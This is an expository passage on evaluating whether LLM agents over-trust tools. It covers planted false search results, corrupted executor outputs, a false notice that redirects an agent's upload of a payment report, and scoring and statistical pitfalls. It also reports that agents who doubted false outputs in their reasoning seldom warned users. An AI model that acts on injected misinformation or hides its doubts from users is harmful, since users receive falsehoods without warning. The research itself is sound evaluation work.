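Evaluators most often judge over-trust against the agent's own knowledge. They ask the question without the tool, and if the agent answers correctly, they count a later switch to the tool's false answer as over-trust. The override rate uses this standard, which doesn't account for the tool's reliability. In the example, that reliability determines whether switching is right.

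Reliance can also be judged against the tool's known reliability, but few experiments tell the agent what that is. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) does, in 324 written scenarios about working with an imperfect partner. The rules state how the partner performs and the costs of checking and of mistakes. Chu and Huang can therefore calculate which action has the lowest expected cost at each of three steps, and they count both excessive reliance and needless checking as errors. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the optimal action at all three steps in 96.9% of the scenarios, while the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. Because the scenarios test whether a model can act on a stated reliability, the results don't show whether it can judge how reliable a real search engine is.

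Agents should also trust some real tools more than others. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that web search made agents severely overconfident, whereas code interpreters brought their confidence closer to their accuracy.

Under the third standard, an agent over-trusts a tool when it follows the output despite contrary evidence that it has read or could easily get. Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, count a failure when an agent acts on a claim without checking it against available current evidence, and the action is wrong. In one case, the user asks an agent to upload a payment report to a given address. The agent reads a false notice that the address is out of date and uses the notice's address instead, although it could have verified that the original still worked. Agents took the wrong action in 3,206 of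 3,850 runs (83%). That figure doesn't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary work, because the case generator used feedback from earlier runs to write later cases.

The three standards can give different results. An agent with no knowledge of Andrew Wood's career can't fail the first, but it fails the third if it answers "Green River" after reading a page that names Malfunkshun and gives good reason to believe that answer. Conditional deference in *DRNoise* relies on the third standard, since the agent could still access the true records.

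### Planting false results in three tools

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test based on the agent's own knowledge. They tested 14 models with three tools and altered only the part of each tool's output that mattered for the answer.

Agents used the first tool, a web search, to answer 418 factual questions. A language model rewrote the search results to support a false answer chosen in advance. For the question of who is chancellor of Germany, the plausible false answer was the former chancellor Olaf Scholz, the invented one was "Teslan Fengrave", and the unrelated one was "11", the answer to a different question.

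The second tool was a sub-agent, another language model that summarises a document on request. The experimenters either replaced a main claim in its summary with a false one or added a false claim. One altered summary said that the Transformer, a neural network design based on a mechanism called attention, uses convolution instead.

The third was a code executor, which ran the agent's Python code on 300 arithmetic problems. The experimenters multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor and also reversed the sign for half of the problems.

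The adoption rate is the share of runs exposed to the false content in which the final answer uses it. The override rate is the same share, but only for items the model answered correctly in at least two of three runs without the tool. For the code executor, the denominator includes every scheduled run, so a run that failed or skipped the tool is counted as if the model had resisted the false output.

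| Tool | False content | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Invented name or extreme value | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | One claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | One false claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Numbers wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
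| Code executor | Numbers wrong by a factor of about 2 to 100 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

No model resisted all three tools. Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted the plausible false answer in 41.1% of exposed search runs, the lowest rate of the 14 models, but in only 8.3% of code executor runs. GPT-5.4-nano adopted it in 83.4% of exposed search runs and 60.4% of code executor runs.

The search results fit the Bayesian account fairly well. Agents adopted invented answers, such as an unfamiliar name for the new chancellor, about three times as often as unrelated ones, such as a number, which an agent can rule out more easily. Even so, they adopted an unrelated answer in about one in eight exposed runs, which no reasonable estimate of a search engine's reliability could justify.

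Stronger models did better but still adopted many false answers. On a subset of 90 search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates of 48.9% to 59.3% and override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%. The override rates are uncertain because each question had only one run without the tool. The interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%.

In tasks that combined a factual lookup with a calculation, six models averaged more than 98% accuracy when the tool outputs were correct. When both outputs were corrupted, average accuracy was 26.2% if the lookup went to a sub-agent and 19.8% if it went to web search.

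### Does a correct answer without the tool show knowledge?

A model can be right by luck, and requiring two correct answers out of three only partly excludes this. Yang and colleagues also tested seven models on questions about long documents with four answer options each. A model that guesses afresh in every run gets at least two of three right with probability

$$3\left(\tfrac14\right)^2\left(\tfrac34\right) + \left(\tfrac14\right)^3 = \tfrac{10}{64} \approx 15.6\%.$$

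A model that makes the same guess every time passes on 25% of the questions by luck. One model in this test answered 28.3% correctly without the tool, so luck could account for most of the questions it appeared to know, and its override rate of 93.9% doesn't show that it gave up much knowledge. Agents also had good reason to follow the sub-agent's reports, since they averaged 99.2% accuracy when the reports were correct.

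Luck can't explain the arithmetic results, because a model won't guess an answer to three decimal places twice in three attempts. But a model may be able to solve a problem and still have good reason to trust the tool more than itself. Suppose it solves 90% of problems alone, Python gets 99.9% right, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that Python is right are

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.999}{0.9 \times 0.001} = 111 \text{ to } 1.$$

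The override rate counts only problems that the model can solve, but the model doesn't know in advance which ones those are. If the executor's output looks believable, accepting it may be the best policy even though this sometimes replaces a correct answer. The override rate is useful because it measures how many correct answers the model loses by following a bad tool, but not every override is unreasonable.

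A positive number raised to a power is never negative, so an agent has good reason to reject a negative result, however reliable the interpreter usually is. Agents noticed many of these sign errors. On problems they could solve alone, they adopted 50.9% of the corrupted outputs that kept the correct sign and 15.5% of those that reversed it. The 15.5% is much better evidence of over-trust than the 50.9%.

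The prompt may also have contributed to the code executor results. Agents with the tool were told to use it to solve the problem, while agents without it were told to solve the problem themselves. When Yang and colleagues gave six models the same wrong numbers as information from the user, the override rate was 0.2%, compared with 39.4% when the numbers came from the executor. They caution that the two conditions also differ in tool access and in how the interaction unfolds. In web search, where the prompt only mentioned that a tool was available, false information from the user was about as persuasive as false search results.

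For web search, the clearest cases of over-trust involve questions whose answers never change, because events since training can't justify abandoning a correct answer. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several answered "Albert II" after receiving altered search results. The override rate on such questions was 53.9%, almost the same as for quickly changing facts (56.1%).

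Even here, the design gave the agents some reason to accept the false answer. It was a replacement design, in which the altered results never contained the correct answer. An agent that searched three times would find what looked like confirmation of the same false answer from several websites.

### What the override rate leaves out

The override rate covers only questions that the model can answer alone. Average accuracy without web search was 54.7%. If the exposed runs had about the same share of questions that the model could answer alone, the average rates imply that agents adopted the false answer on roughly 82% of the remaining questions. On those questions, the agents had no correct answer of their own to compare with the tool's, but that doesn't mean it was always reasonable to adopt the tool's answer.

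An agent may know enough to reject a false answer without knowing the right one. It might not remember which band Andrew Wood sang in before Mother Love Bone, but might know that a tool's answer of "Green River" is wrong because that band had a different singer. It could also notice that the answer is the wrong type, such as a number when the question asks for a person. To detect over-trust in these cases, an evaluator could ask the model how likely the false answer is before showing it the tool's output, as well as testing whether it can produce the true one.

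The override rate is useless on benchmarks built from invented records, such as *DRNoise*, because no model can know the answers in advance. The evaluator has to use contrary evidence as the standard instead.

### Agents that doubt a result and still pass it on

Two of the models that Yang and colleagues tested make their full reasoning available. In runs that ended in the executor's false number, Qwen3-30B's reasoning mentioned a conflict or problem with the output 87.9% of the time and the correct value 73.0% of the time. For the larger Qwen3-235B, the figures were 96.0% and 64.2%. In web search, where checking a fact is harder than redoing a sum, the reasoning mentioned a conflict in 49.9% of the runs where Qwen3-30B adopted the false answer and 59.3% of those where Qwen3-235B did.

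Agents seldom told the user about these doubts. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the final answers that used false search or executor content included a warning about it. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which gave a warning in about half of its search runs of this kind, the figure was 1.5%. Failing to warn the user is a separate fault from over-trust. An agent might reasonably decide that Python is more likely to be right than its own arithmetic, but the user would still want to know that the two results differed.

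These traces show that a failure to notice the problem can't explain many of the adoptions. They don't show how much difference doubt makes, because the analysis covered only runs that ended in the false answer. If agents that rejected the false output expressed doubt in nearly every run, doubt would still be a good sign of resistance. The figures may also overstate how often agents suspected the false value itself, because the "conflict" label includes remarks about rounding and formatting. Only summaries of the reasoning were available for GPT and Gemini, and there were very few for Gemini's executor runs, so the rates can't be compared across companies.

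### From ignoring the text to believing it

Earlier research focused on the opposite error. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer in a passage with another name and checked whether the model gave the new name. *DisentQA* (2022) summarises the finding as over-reliance on memorised knowledge. In the running example, a passage would state that Wood had sung in Green River, and a model that still answered "Malfunkshun" would be wrong, because its task was to answer from the passage. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the same answer would count as resistance to misinformation.

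Longpre and colleagues used a measure called the memorisation ratio. If $p_o$ is the number of questions on which the model gives the original answer and $p_s$ the number on which it gives the substitute, then

$$MR = \frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}.$$

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio can mean either that the model abandoned what it knew or that it never knew the original answer. The override rate avoids this ambiguity by testing the model's knowledge first.

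Later studies considered both errors. Yang and colleagues cite *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which also put conflicting passages directly in the prompt and whose title refers to the two extremes. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how often models used a passage when only the passage was right and when only their own earlier answer was right.

| Model | Used the passage when only it was right | Used the passage when only the model's own answer was right | Kept its own answer when only that was right |
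|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 40.1% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86.0% | 49.0% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% | 32.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% | 23.7% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct passages equally often, but GPT-4o accepted almost twice as many false ones. Claude Opus's lower adoption rate here therefore reflects better judgement rather than a general tendency to reject passages.

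### Why an adoption rate is not enough

An agent that ignores every tool has an adoption rate of zero, and its tools are useless. An evaluator therefore has to measure acceptance of correct and of false outputs in the same agent. How the two errors trade off depends on how often the tool is right when it disagrees with the model. If that share is $\pi$, the accuracy on such disagreements is

$$\pi a + (1-\pi)k,$$

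where $a$ is how often the agent accepts a correct output and $k$ is how often it keeps its own correct answer. The next table applies the *ClashEval* rates to three values of $\pi$, assuming that exactly one side is right and that the rates stay the same.

| Share of disagreements in which the tool is right | Claude Opus | GPT-4o | Always follows the tool | Never follows the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
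| 10% | 62% | 38% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 74% | 62% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 87% | 85% | 90% | 10% |

If a tool is right in 90% of disagreements, an agent that copies it blindly does better than either model. But the same agent would have the worst possible adoption rate in a test that plants false outputs.

Some evaluations measure two kinds of error but still reward distrust. In *The Web Tool Trap*, Guo, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested ten browsing models and found that they incorporated 28.0% to 67.7% of the false information they retrieved and made unnecessary searches at rates of 24.8% to 52.9%. An agent that never searched would do well on both measures because it would retrieve no false information and make no unnecessary searches.

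In mathematical reasoning, models sometimes trust a wrong tool result and sometimes ignore a correct one. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) addresses both errors with a method that has the model accept a result if a confidence score reaches a set threshold. Raising the threshold makes the model accept fewer wrong results but may also make it accept fewer correct ones.

### What it costs to make agents more sceptical

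Yang and colleagues tested three added instructions on six models, using both correct and false tool outputs. The instructions were to compare the output with the agent's own knowledge and the task's limits ("Compare"), to run a different check if the output conflicted with either ("Verify"), and to report unresolved conflicts to the user ("Disclose"). The table gives accuracy with correct outputs and how often the models adopted plausible false ones.

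| Tool | Measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Web search | Adoption rate | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | Accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent | Adoption rate | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor | Accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor | Adoption rate | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

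"Compare" reduced adoption most for web search and the sub-agent, but it also lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points when those tools were right. "Verify" caused almost no such loss. Its small effect in web search may be due more to the experiment than to checking itself, because a follow-up search returned the same false answer. The executor's errors were easier to detect, since an agent that asked it to print 1 would have got a different number.

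The averages do not show that the "compare" instruction made Qwen3-30B generally distrustful of search results. With the instruction, the model saw the false answer in 204 of 418 search runs (49%), down from 90% without it. Its adoption rate, which counts only exposed runs, barely changed, from 81.9% to 77.9%. Over all runs, the share that ended in the false answer fell from 74% to 38%, mainly because the model saw that answer in far fewer runs. The instruction also lowered the model's accuracy with correct results from 90.7% to 71.5%. An evaluator who looked only at the adoption rate would see a slight improvement in judgement and miss the larger changes in exposure and accuracy.

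Changes in exposure can also make an instruction look more effective than it is. GPT-5.4-mini's adoption rate fell from 72.0% to 56.1% with the "compare" instruction, but the model also encountered the false answer on many questions where it hadn't before, and it rarely adopted the answer on those questions. On the 316 questions where it encountered the false answer in both conditions, adoption fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

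Reliability labels on the search results also had little effect. When told to consider the label, agents adopted the false answer in 71.5% of exposed runs if every result was labelled 0.10 reliable, and in 73.7% if the label was 0.95. In the opening example, the odds would favour A by 27 to 1 if the tool were right 10% of the time, so the difference should be much larger on questions that the agent can answer alone. The experimenters labelled only false results, so the test doesn't show whether a low label would make agents reject correct results.

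Training was no more successful. Four standard methods reduced adoption by at most 6.1 points, for Gemma-4-31B, whose accuracy with correct results also fell by 7.2 points. A fifth method trained Gemma-4-12B on a mixture of correct and false search results. The model's accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and adoption among the exposed runs rose slightly.

The clearest case of a misleadingly good adoption rate came from changing Qwen3-30B's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes. A small change lowered the model's adoption of false executor outputs from 58% to 45% without affecting its accuracy when the outputs were correct. A change four times as strong lowered adoption to 3%, but accuracy with correct outputs fell from 100% to 10%.

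A warning can work better when the agent has direct evidence of its own. When the tool in *ToolGate* falsely reported an object as absent, the sceptical prompt raised the agent's average belief that the object was present from 0.142 to 0.461. When the tool was right, the prompt changed that belief only from 0.993 to 0.991.

### Copying a tool that is usually better

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) shows how hard it can be to separate over-trust from sensible reliance. The study's agents classified research papers in a citation network into 40 subjects. One tool was a graph neural network, a model that predicts a paper's subject from its text and its links to other papers. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as this tool 97.6% to 99.2% of the time.

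| Share of linked papers on the same subject | Agent without a tool | Agent with the tool | Best of three methods for each paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16% | 29% | 41% |
| Medium | 20% | 44% | 62% |
| High | 42% | 71% | 93% |

Copying the tool was clearly better than working without it. Copying falls short only when compared with the last column, where an oracle that knows the correct answer picks the best method for each paper: this tool, a tool that lists the subjects of linked papers, or no tool. No real agent could choose this well. Wang and Vemuri chose the method using information available beforehand, such as the network's confidence, and recovered at most about a third of the difference between copying and the oracle. Much of the remaining difference may come from errors that an agent had no way to recognise, and missing those is not over-trust.

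The tool also offered an anomaly score meant to flag papers on which the prediction was likely to be wrong. The agent could make six calls, but in 83% of cases it made only one, reading the predicted subject without checking the score. This is better evidence of over-trust than the near-perfect agreement, although it doesn't show how many errors the score would have caught.

Models can also check too much. In 32 of the scenarios that Chu and Huang wrote, an optional test of a partner cost more than it was worth, yet Claude Sonnet 5 bought the test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one scenario, the test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models bought it.

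## Which scoring and sampling choices can change the conclusion?

Two evaluators can report very different adoption rates from the same runs because each has to decide which questions to count, how to classify answers that are neither correct nor the planted falsehood, and how many of the changes in answers would have happened by chance.

### Which tasks the rate covers

On *DRNoise*, GPT-5.4's conditional deference was 84% with dense retrieval and 100% with BM25. These rates can't be used to rank the retrievers, because the first covers 81 solved tasks and the second only 23. A fair comparison would use the tasks that the agent solved with both retrievers.

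The published totals don't determine the result of that comparison. Between 4 and 23 tasks belong to both sets. With BM25, the agent gave the planted answer on all of these shared tasks. With dense retrieval, it avoided the planted answer on 13 of its 81 solved tasks, but the totals don't show how many of those 13 it also solved with BM25. Even if all 23 BM25 tasks are shared, the agent could have given the planted answer with dense retrieval on anywhere from 10 (43%) to all 23 of them.

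The task-by-task records would give the answer, but the comparison would exclude at least 58 of the 81 tasks solved with dense retrieval. It would keep only the tasks that keyword search can also handle, which may be unusually easy. There would be at most 23 of these, and even a result of 23 out of 23 has a 95% confidence interval that starts at 85%.

An evaluator can instead count planted answers over all 100 tasks, which are the same for both retrievers. With dense retrieval, GPT-5.4 gave 87 planted answers, including one on each of the 19 tasks it had failed in the clean condition. The rate over all tasks shows how often a user would receive the falsehood, while conditional deference shows how often the agent gave it on tasks it had solved in the clean condition.

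A small denominator also makes the rate unstable. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only slightly because it could solve few tasks to begin with, so its conditional deference of 61% is a better guide to over-trust. But in a single run, one task changes that rate by almost 8 points, compared with about one point for GPT-5.4.

Including runs in which the agent never saw the false document can also lower the adoption rate. On the 81 solved tasks, the agent adopted the false answer 67 times when it came from the official audit report and 68 times when it came from the trade review. However, the search failed to return the audit report in 6 of the 100 runs. If all six were among the 81 tasks, the agent adopted the answer in 67 of the 75 runs in which it saw the report, or 89%, which would make the audit report more persuasive than the trade review.

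### Answers that change by chance

Suppose an agent solves every question with probability 0.6. An evaluator runs the agent once on each question, keeps the questions it solved, and runs those again with nothing changed. The agent will fail on about 40% of them. If the evaluator had planted a false document before the second run, the document would seem to have caused all those failures.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how large this effect is. If the agent solves question $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected share of solved questions that fail on a rerun is

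$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

An agent that always solves 60% of the questions and never solves the rest also has an accuracy of 60%, but it solves the same questions again on a rerun.

Real agents can come close to the 40%. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports three identical runs of one agent on 107 operations research tasks. The agent solved 47 tasks at least once but only 14 in all three runs. These counts imply that, on average, the agent failed between 31% and 44% of the tasks in one run that it solved in another.

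Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable token, doesn't make runs repeatable. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail across two equivalent runs at that setting. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces such differences to rounding in the hardware and to the way servers group requests, among other causes. In one pair of runs from that paper, the agent wrote the same 93 tokens and then chose slightly different words. One run then searched a single file and didn't fix the bug, while the other searched a whole directory and fixed it.

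An evaluator can run the clean condition twice to measure how often solved questions are lost by chance. The harm from the false document is then the share of solved questions lost when it is present minus the share lost in the second clean run. Pagadala and colleagues used this control to test whether a wrong answer in the conversation changed which pages Qwen3.5 retrieved. The agent retrieved 52% of the pages from its first clean run when the wrong answer was present and 51% in a second clean run, so the low overlap is not evidence that the wrong answer changed retrieval.

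The same control, repeating a question unchanged, can also change conclusions about position bias. Evaluators often reorder the options in a multiple-choice question to see whether a model's answer depends on their position. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that reordering changed the answers of closed models about as often as asking again in the same order. Only gpt-6-luna changed its answers clearly more often when the options were reordered.

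Counting only the planted answer also helps, because chance failures usually scatter over many wrong answers. Of the 69 tasks that GPT-5.4 lost on DRNoise, 68 ended in the planted answer, which chance can't plausibly explain. Still, the agent may have solved some of those 68 by luck and would have failed them anyway. If it had solved 10 tasks by luck and gave the planted answer on all of them, the document displaced a repeatable correct answer on 58 of the other 71 tasks, or 82%. That is barely less than the uncorrected 84%, but the correction could matter for an agent that seldom adopts falsehoods.

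The planted answer must also be one the agent wouldn't otherwise give, which a yes-or-no question can't ensure. In the search runs by Pagadala and colleagues, where the false claim was the model's own earlier mistake, the agents gave that false answer in 2% to 3% of runs even when nobody had mentioned it.

### Questions on which the model was already unsure

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, show how much the choice of questions matters when a user disputes a model's answer. They replayed conversations containing a question, an answer and the user's objection, and compared the results with those from the same conversations without the objection. Even without the objection, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers in one part of the test.

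In some runs, Huang and Zhang replaced the model's usual answer with one it gave only occasionally. Most models then tended to return to their usual answer almost regardless of what the user said. They conclude that these changes mostly reflect the model's normal preferences, not deference to the user. A question that an agent answered correctly once by luck can mislead an evaluator in the same way, since the agent will probably return to its usual wrong answer.

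The mix of questions also affects the average. When the user stated an opposing opinion fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often than in the control. On the ten moral questions where its own answers were most divided, the difference was 91.7 points. A benchmark with more such questions would make the same model look far more compliant.

### Wrong answers, refusals and missing answers

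A run in the noisy condition that doesn't reach the correct answer can end in the planted answer, another wrong answer, an abstention or no answer. DRNoise's grader counts only the planted answer as deference and treats the rest as plain errors. An agent that often fails to finish would therefore get a low deference rate even if it never rejected the planted answer.

Leaving out abstentions can reverse a ranking. Pagadala and colleagues gave four models on-topic passages that didn't settle the question, along with a hedged version of each model's earlier wrong answer. The table shows how often each model repeated that answer, first as a share of all responses and then as a share of those that committed to an answer.

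| Model | Share of all responses | Share of committed responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 15.8% | 35.4% |
| Gemma | 30.9% | 64.5% |
| gpt-oss | 41.3% | 52.7% |
| Nemotron | 64.0% | 65.7% |

gpt-oss repeated the error more often than Gemma over all responses, but less often among committed responses, where Gemma repeated it almost as often as Nemotron. The rates for committed responses, in the second column, are hard to compare between conditions because the earlier answer also affects whether a model commits. Gemma abstained on 383 questions when it had only these passages, but adopted the wrong answer on 160 of them after a confident version of that answer. Counting only lost correct answers would miss all 160 cases.

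The opposite mistake is to count every lost answer as an adoption. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, gpt-oss lost 67 correct answers, but it adopted the wrong answer in only 19 of those cases and abstained in more. Counting all 67 as over-trust would more than triple the over-trust count.

Counting only questions that a model had already answered correctly also changes the result. When given complete evidence and a confident version of the wrong answer, the four models adopted that answer in 9.1% of 1,843 model–question pairs. The rate was 5.9% on the 1,641 pairs where the model had answered correctly from the same evidence alone, so it must have been about 35% on the other 202. Pooling the models also hides differences between them, since Nemotron accounts for roughly 144 of the 168 adoptions.

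### Formatting that looks like misplaced trust

Scoring software can mark a correct answer as wrong. In the search experiments by Pagadala and colleagues, the scorer looked for a line that began with "Exact answer:". In 23 of its 203 completed runs, Nemotron put that line in bold, and the scorer recorded no answer. When the decisive passage had been delivered, removing the bold markers raised the number of correct answers from 21 to 25, which changes the size of the result but not its direction.

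The scorer made much larger errors in a test with a small model and artificial records. It rejected correct answers that were followed by a source marker, although the prompt had asked for the marker. It counted 154 of 400 responses as correct without a false hint and none of 400 with the hint, so the hint appeared to reduce accuracy by 38.5 percentage points. When Pagadala and colleagues deleted the markers, all 800 responses were scored as correct, which showed that the hint had changed how often the model added the marker but not its accuracy.

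The scorer can also mark a correct answer wrong because it contains an extra word. In another of their tests, 6 of 12 answers marked wrong gave the right number with a unit or description, such as "115 students" instead of "115". Evaluators can catch these scoring mistakes by reading a sample of the failures from each condition, without knowing which condition each response came from.

### Robustness scores that a weak model can pass

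Scoring rules matter even when an evaluation contains no planted falsehoods. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 1,500 questions with 5 to 100 Wikipedia passages, using two retrievers and three document orders. They defined three measures.

| Measure | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| No-degradation rate | The answer with documents is at least as good as the answer without them |
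| Retrieval size robustness | The answer with more documents is at least as good as with any smaller number |
| Retrieval order robustness | The answer is equally good whichever order the documents come in |

All 11 models scored above 80% on all three metrics, which Cao and colleagues describe as surprisingly robust. But a model that is wrong in every condition gets a perfect score. The no-degradation rate counts a question against a model only if the model answers it correctly without documents and wrongly with them. A model that answers 20% of the questions correctly without documents therefore can't score below 80%, even if it gets all of them wrong with documents.

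Cao and colleagues score order robustness as $1-2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of correctness across the orders. With three orders, a question scores 1 if the model is right every time or wrong every time, and about 0.06 if one order gives a different result from the other two.

Cao and colleagues recognise part of the problem, noting that larger models sometimes had a lower no-degradation rate because they knew more answers to begin with. Mistral-Large did worse than it had unaided on about 14% of the questions. If it had known 60% of the answers, it would have lost about 23% of them. The override rate described earlier divides the number of lost answers by the number the model originally knew.

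They also estimated how much better the models would score if only the best answer to each question, across several conditions, counted. Some of that gain would appear even if the conditions were identical. An agent with a 60% chance of solving each question scores 84% when an evaluator keeps the better of two independent runs. To show that documents caused the difference, the evaluator would have to subtract the gain from picking the best of the same number of runs under a single condition.

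### Comparing the same questions under two conditions

When both conditions use the same questions, an evaluator can compare results question by question. The next table uses counts from Pagadala and colleagues to make this comparison for gpt-oss when it is given complete evidence, with and without its confident earlier wrong answer.

| | Correct with the earlier answer | Not correct with it |
|---|---|---|
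| Correct without the earlier answer | 451 | 17 |
| Not correct without it | 7 | 18 |

Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.9%. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the fall, using only the 24 questions that just one condition answered correctly. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) explains that if the two conditions are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be the correct one on any of these questions. The split should then look like 24 tosses of a fair coin, and one at least as uneven as the observed 17 to 7 would occur 6.4% of the time.

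Pagadala and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to estimate a range for the size of the fall. They drew 493 questions at random from the original 493, allowing repeats and keeping both results for each question together, then recalculated the difference. They did this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences ran from −4.1 to −0.2 points.

The interval excludes zero, but the result of McNemar's test is just short of significance at the usual 5% level. The evidence for a small loss is borderline, and reporting only one of the two results could make it look clearer than it is. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, reports a test and a bootstrap interval together. The choice between them doesn't matter for Nemotron, because its 102 losses and 18 gains are far more uneven than coin tosses would produce.

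Qwen3.5 lost 10 correct answers and gained 10, so its accuracy stayed the same although 20 of the 285 results changed. Only a repeated run without the earlier answer could show whether that is more than normally change between runs.

Pairing makes a test more sensitive because both conditions include the same hard questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a coding test with 164 problems and models near 50% accuracy. To be significant, a difference must be about 11 points in an unpaired comparison, about 8 in a paired one, and 2 to 4 when pairing is combined with averaging over many runs.

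### How many runs are enough?

Wang separates the variation between repeated answers to one question from the variation between questions. If $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(A) = \operatorname{Var}_x(p_x) + \operatorname{E}_x[p_x(1-p_x)],$$

where $p_x$ is the chance of solving question $x$. For the agent that solves everything with probability 0.6, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.24. For the agent that always solves 60% of the questions and never the others, the first is 0.24 and the second is 0. More runs would make the first agent's score more precise but do nothing for the second, which needs more questions.

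Three runs of 100 tasks therefore don't amount to 300 independent tasks. A bootstrap should resample whole tasks and keep all the runs of each task together, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does for paraphrases of the same question. Errors of this kind may be common, since the same paper cites an analysis that found standard errors in typical evaluations were 40% to 60% too small.

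Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs an evaluator needs to detect a real difference between two agents on a fixed set of tasks. For a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, their figures follow

$$n \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of runs per agent, $\sigma$ the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ the difference to detect. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points that they found on 500 coding tasks, detecting a difference of 2 points takes nine runs.

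On DRNoise, GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false document had a standard deviation of 2.9 points over three runs. By the same formula, detecting a 5-point difference would take about six runs per condition. One run is enough to show a fall of more than 60 points, but not to rank prompts as close as the "verify" and "enforce" instructions, which led to 67 and 64 correct answers.

The choice of baseline run can also make a remedy look more effective than it is. The designers compared each added instruction with a single run that had 12 correct answers, although the average over three runs was 15.7. The generic instruction to check the evidence raised the score to 28, a gain of 16 points over the single run but about 12 over the average.

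### The minimum to report

Readers can't choose between these interpretations unless the evaluator publishes the counts behind the rates. At a minimum, they need to know how often the agent saw the false evidence, how every run ended, which runs each percentage covers, how much the agent could search and write, and how many times the evaluator ran each condition. The DRNoise results for GPT-5.4 with dense retrieval show that this takes little space.

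| What to state | GPT-5.4 on DRNoise |
|---|---|
| Exposure | False document returned in 100 of 100 noisy runs, and a complete set of true records in 16 |
| Outcomes on the 81 tasks solved in the clean run | 68 planted answers, 12 correct, 1 neither |
| Outcomes on the other 19 tasks | 19 planted answers |
| Denominators | 68 of 81 solved tasks (84%), and 87 of all 100 tasks (87%) |
| Budget | Up to 100 search rounds, five excerpts of 512 tokens per search, and 32,768 tokens of output |
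| Repeated runs | Three per condition for the main comparison, one for the follow-up tests |

The outcome "neither" should distinguish other wrong answers from abstentions and from runs without an answer. The evaluator should also report how many tasks the agent solved in one clean run but failed in another. The designers could calculate this from the three clean runs they already have.
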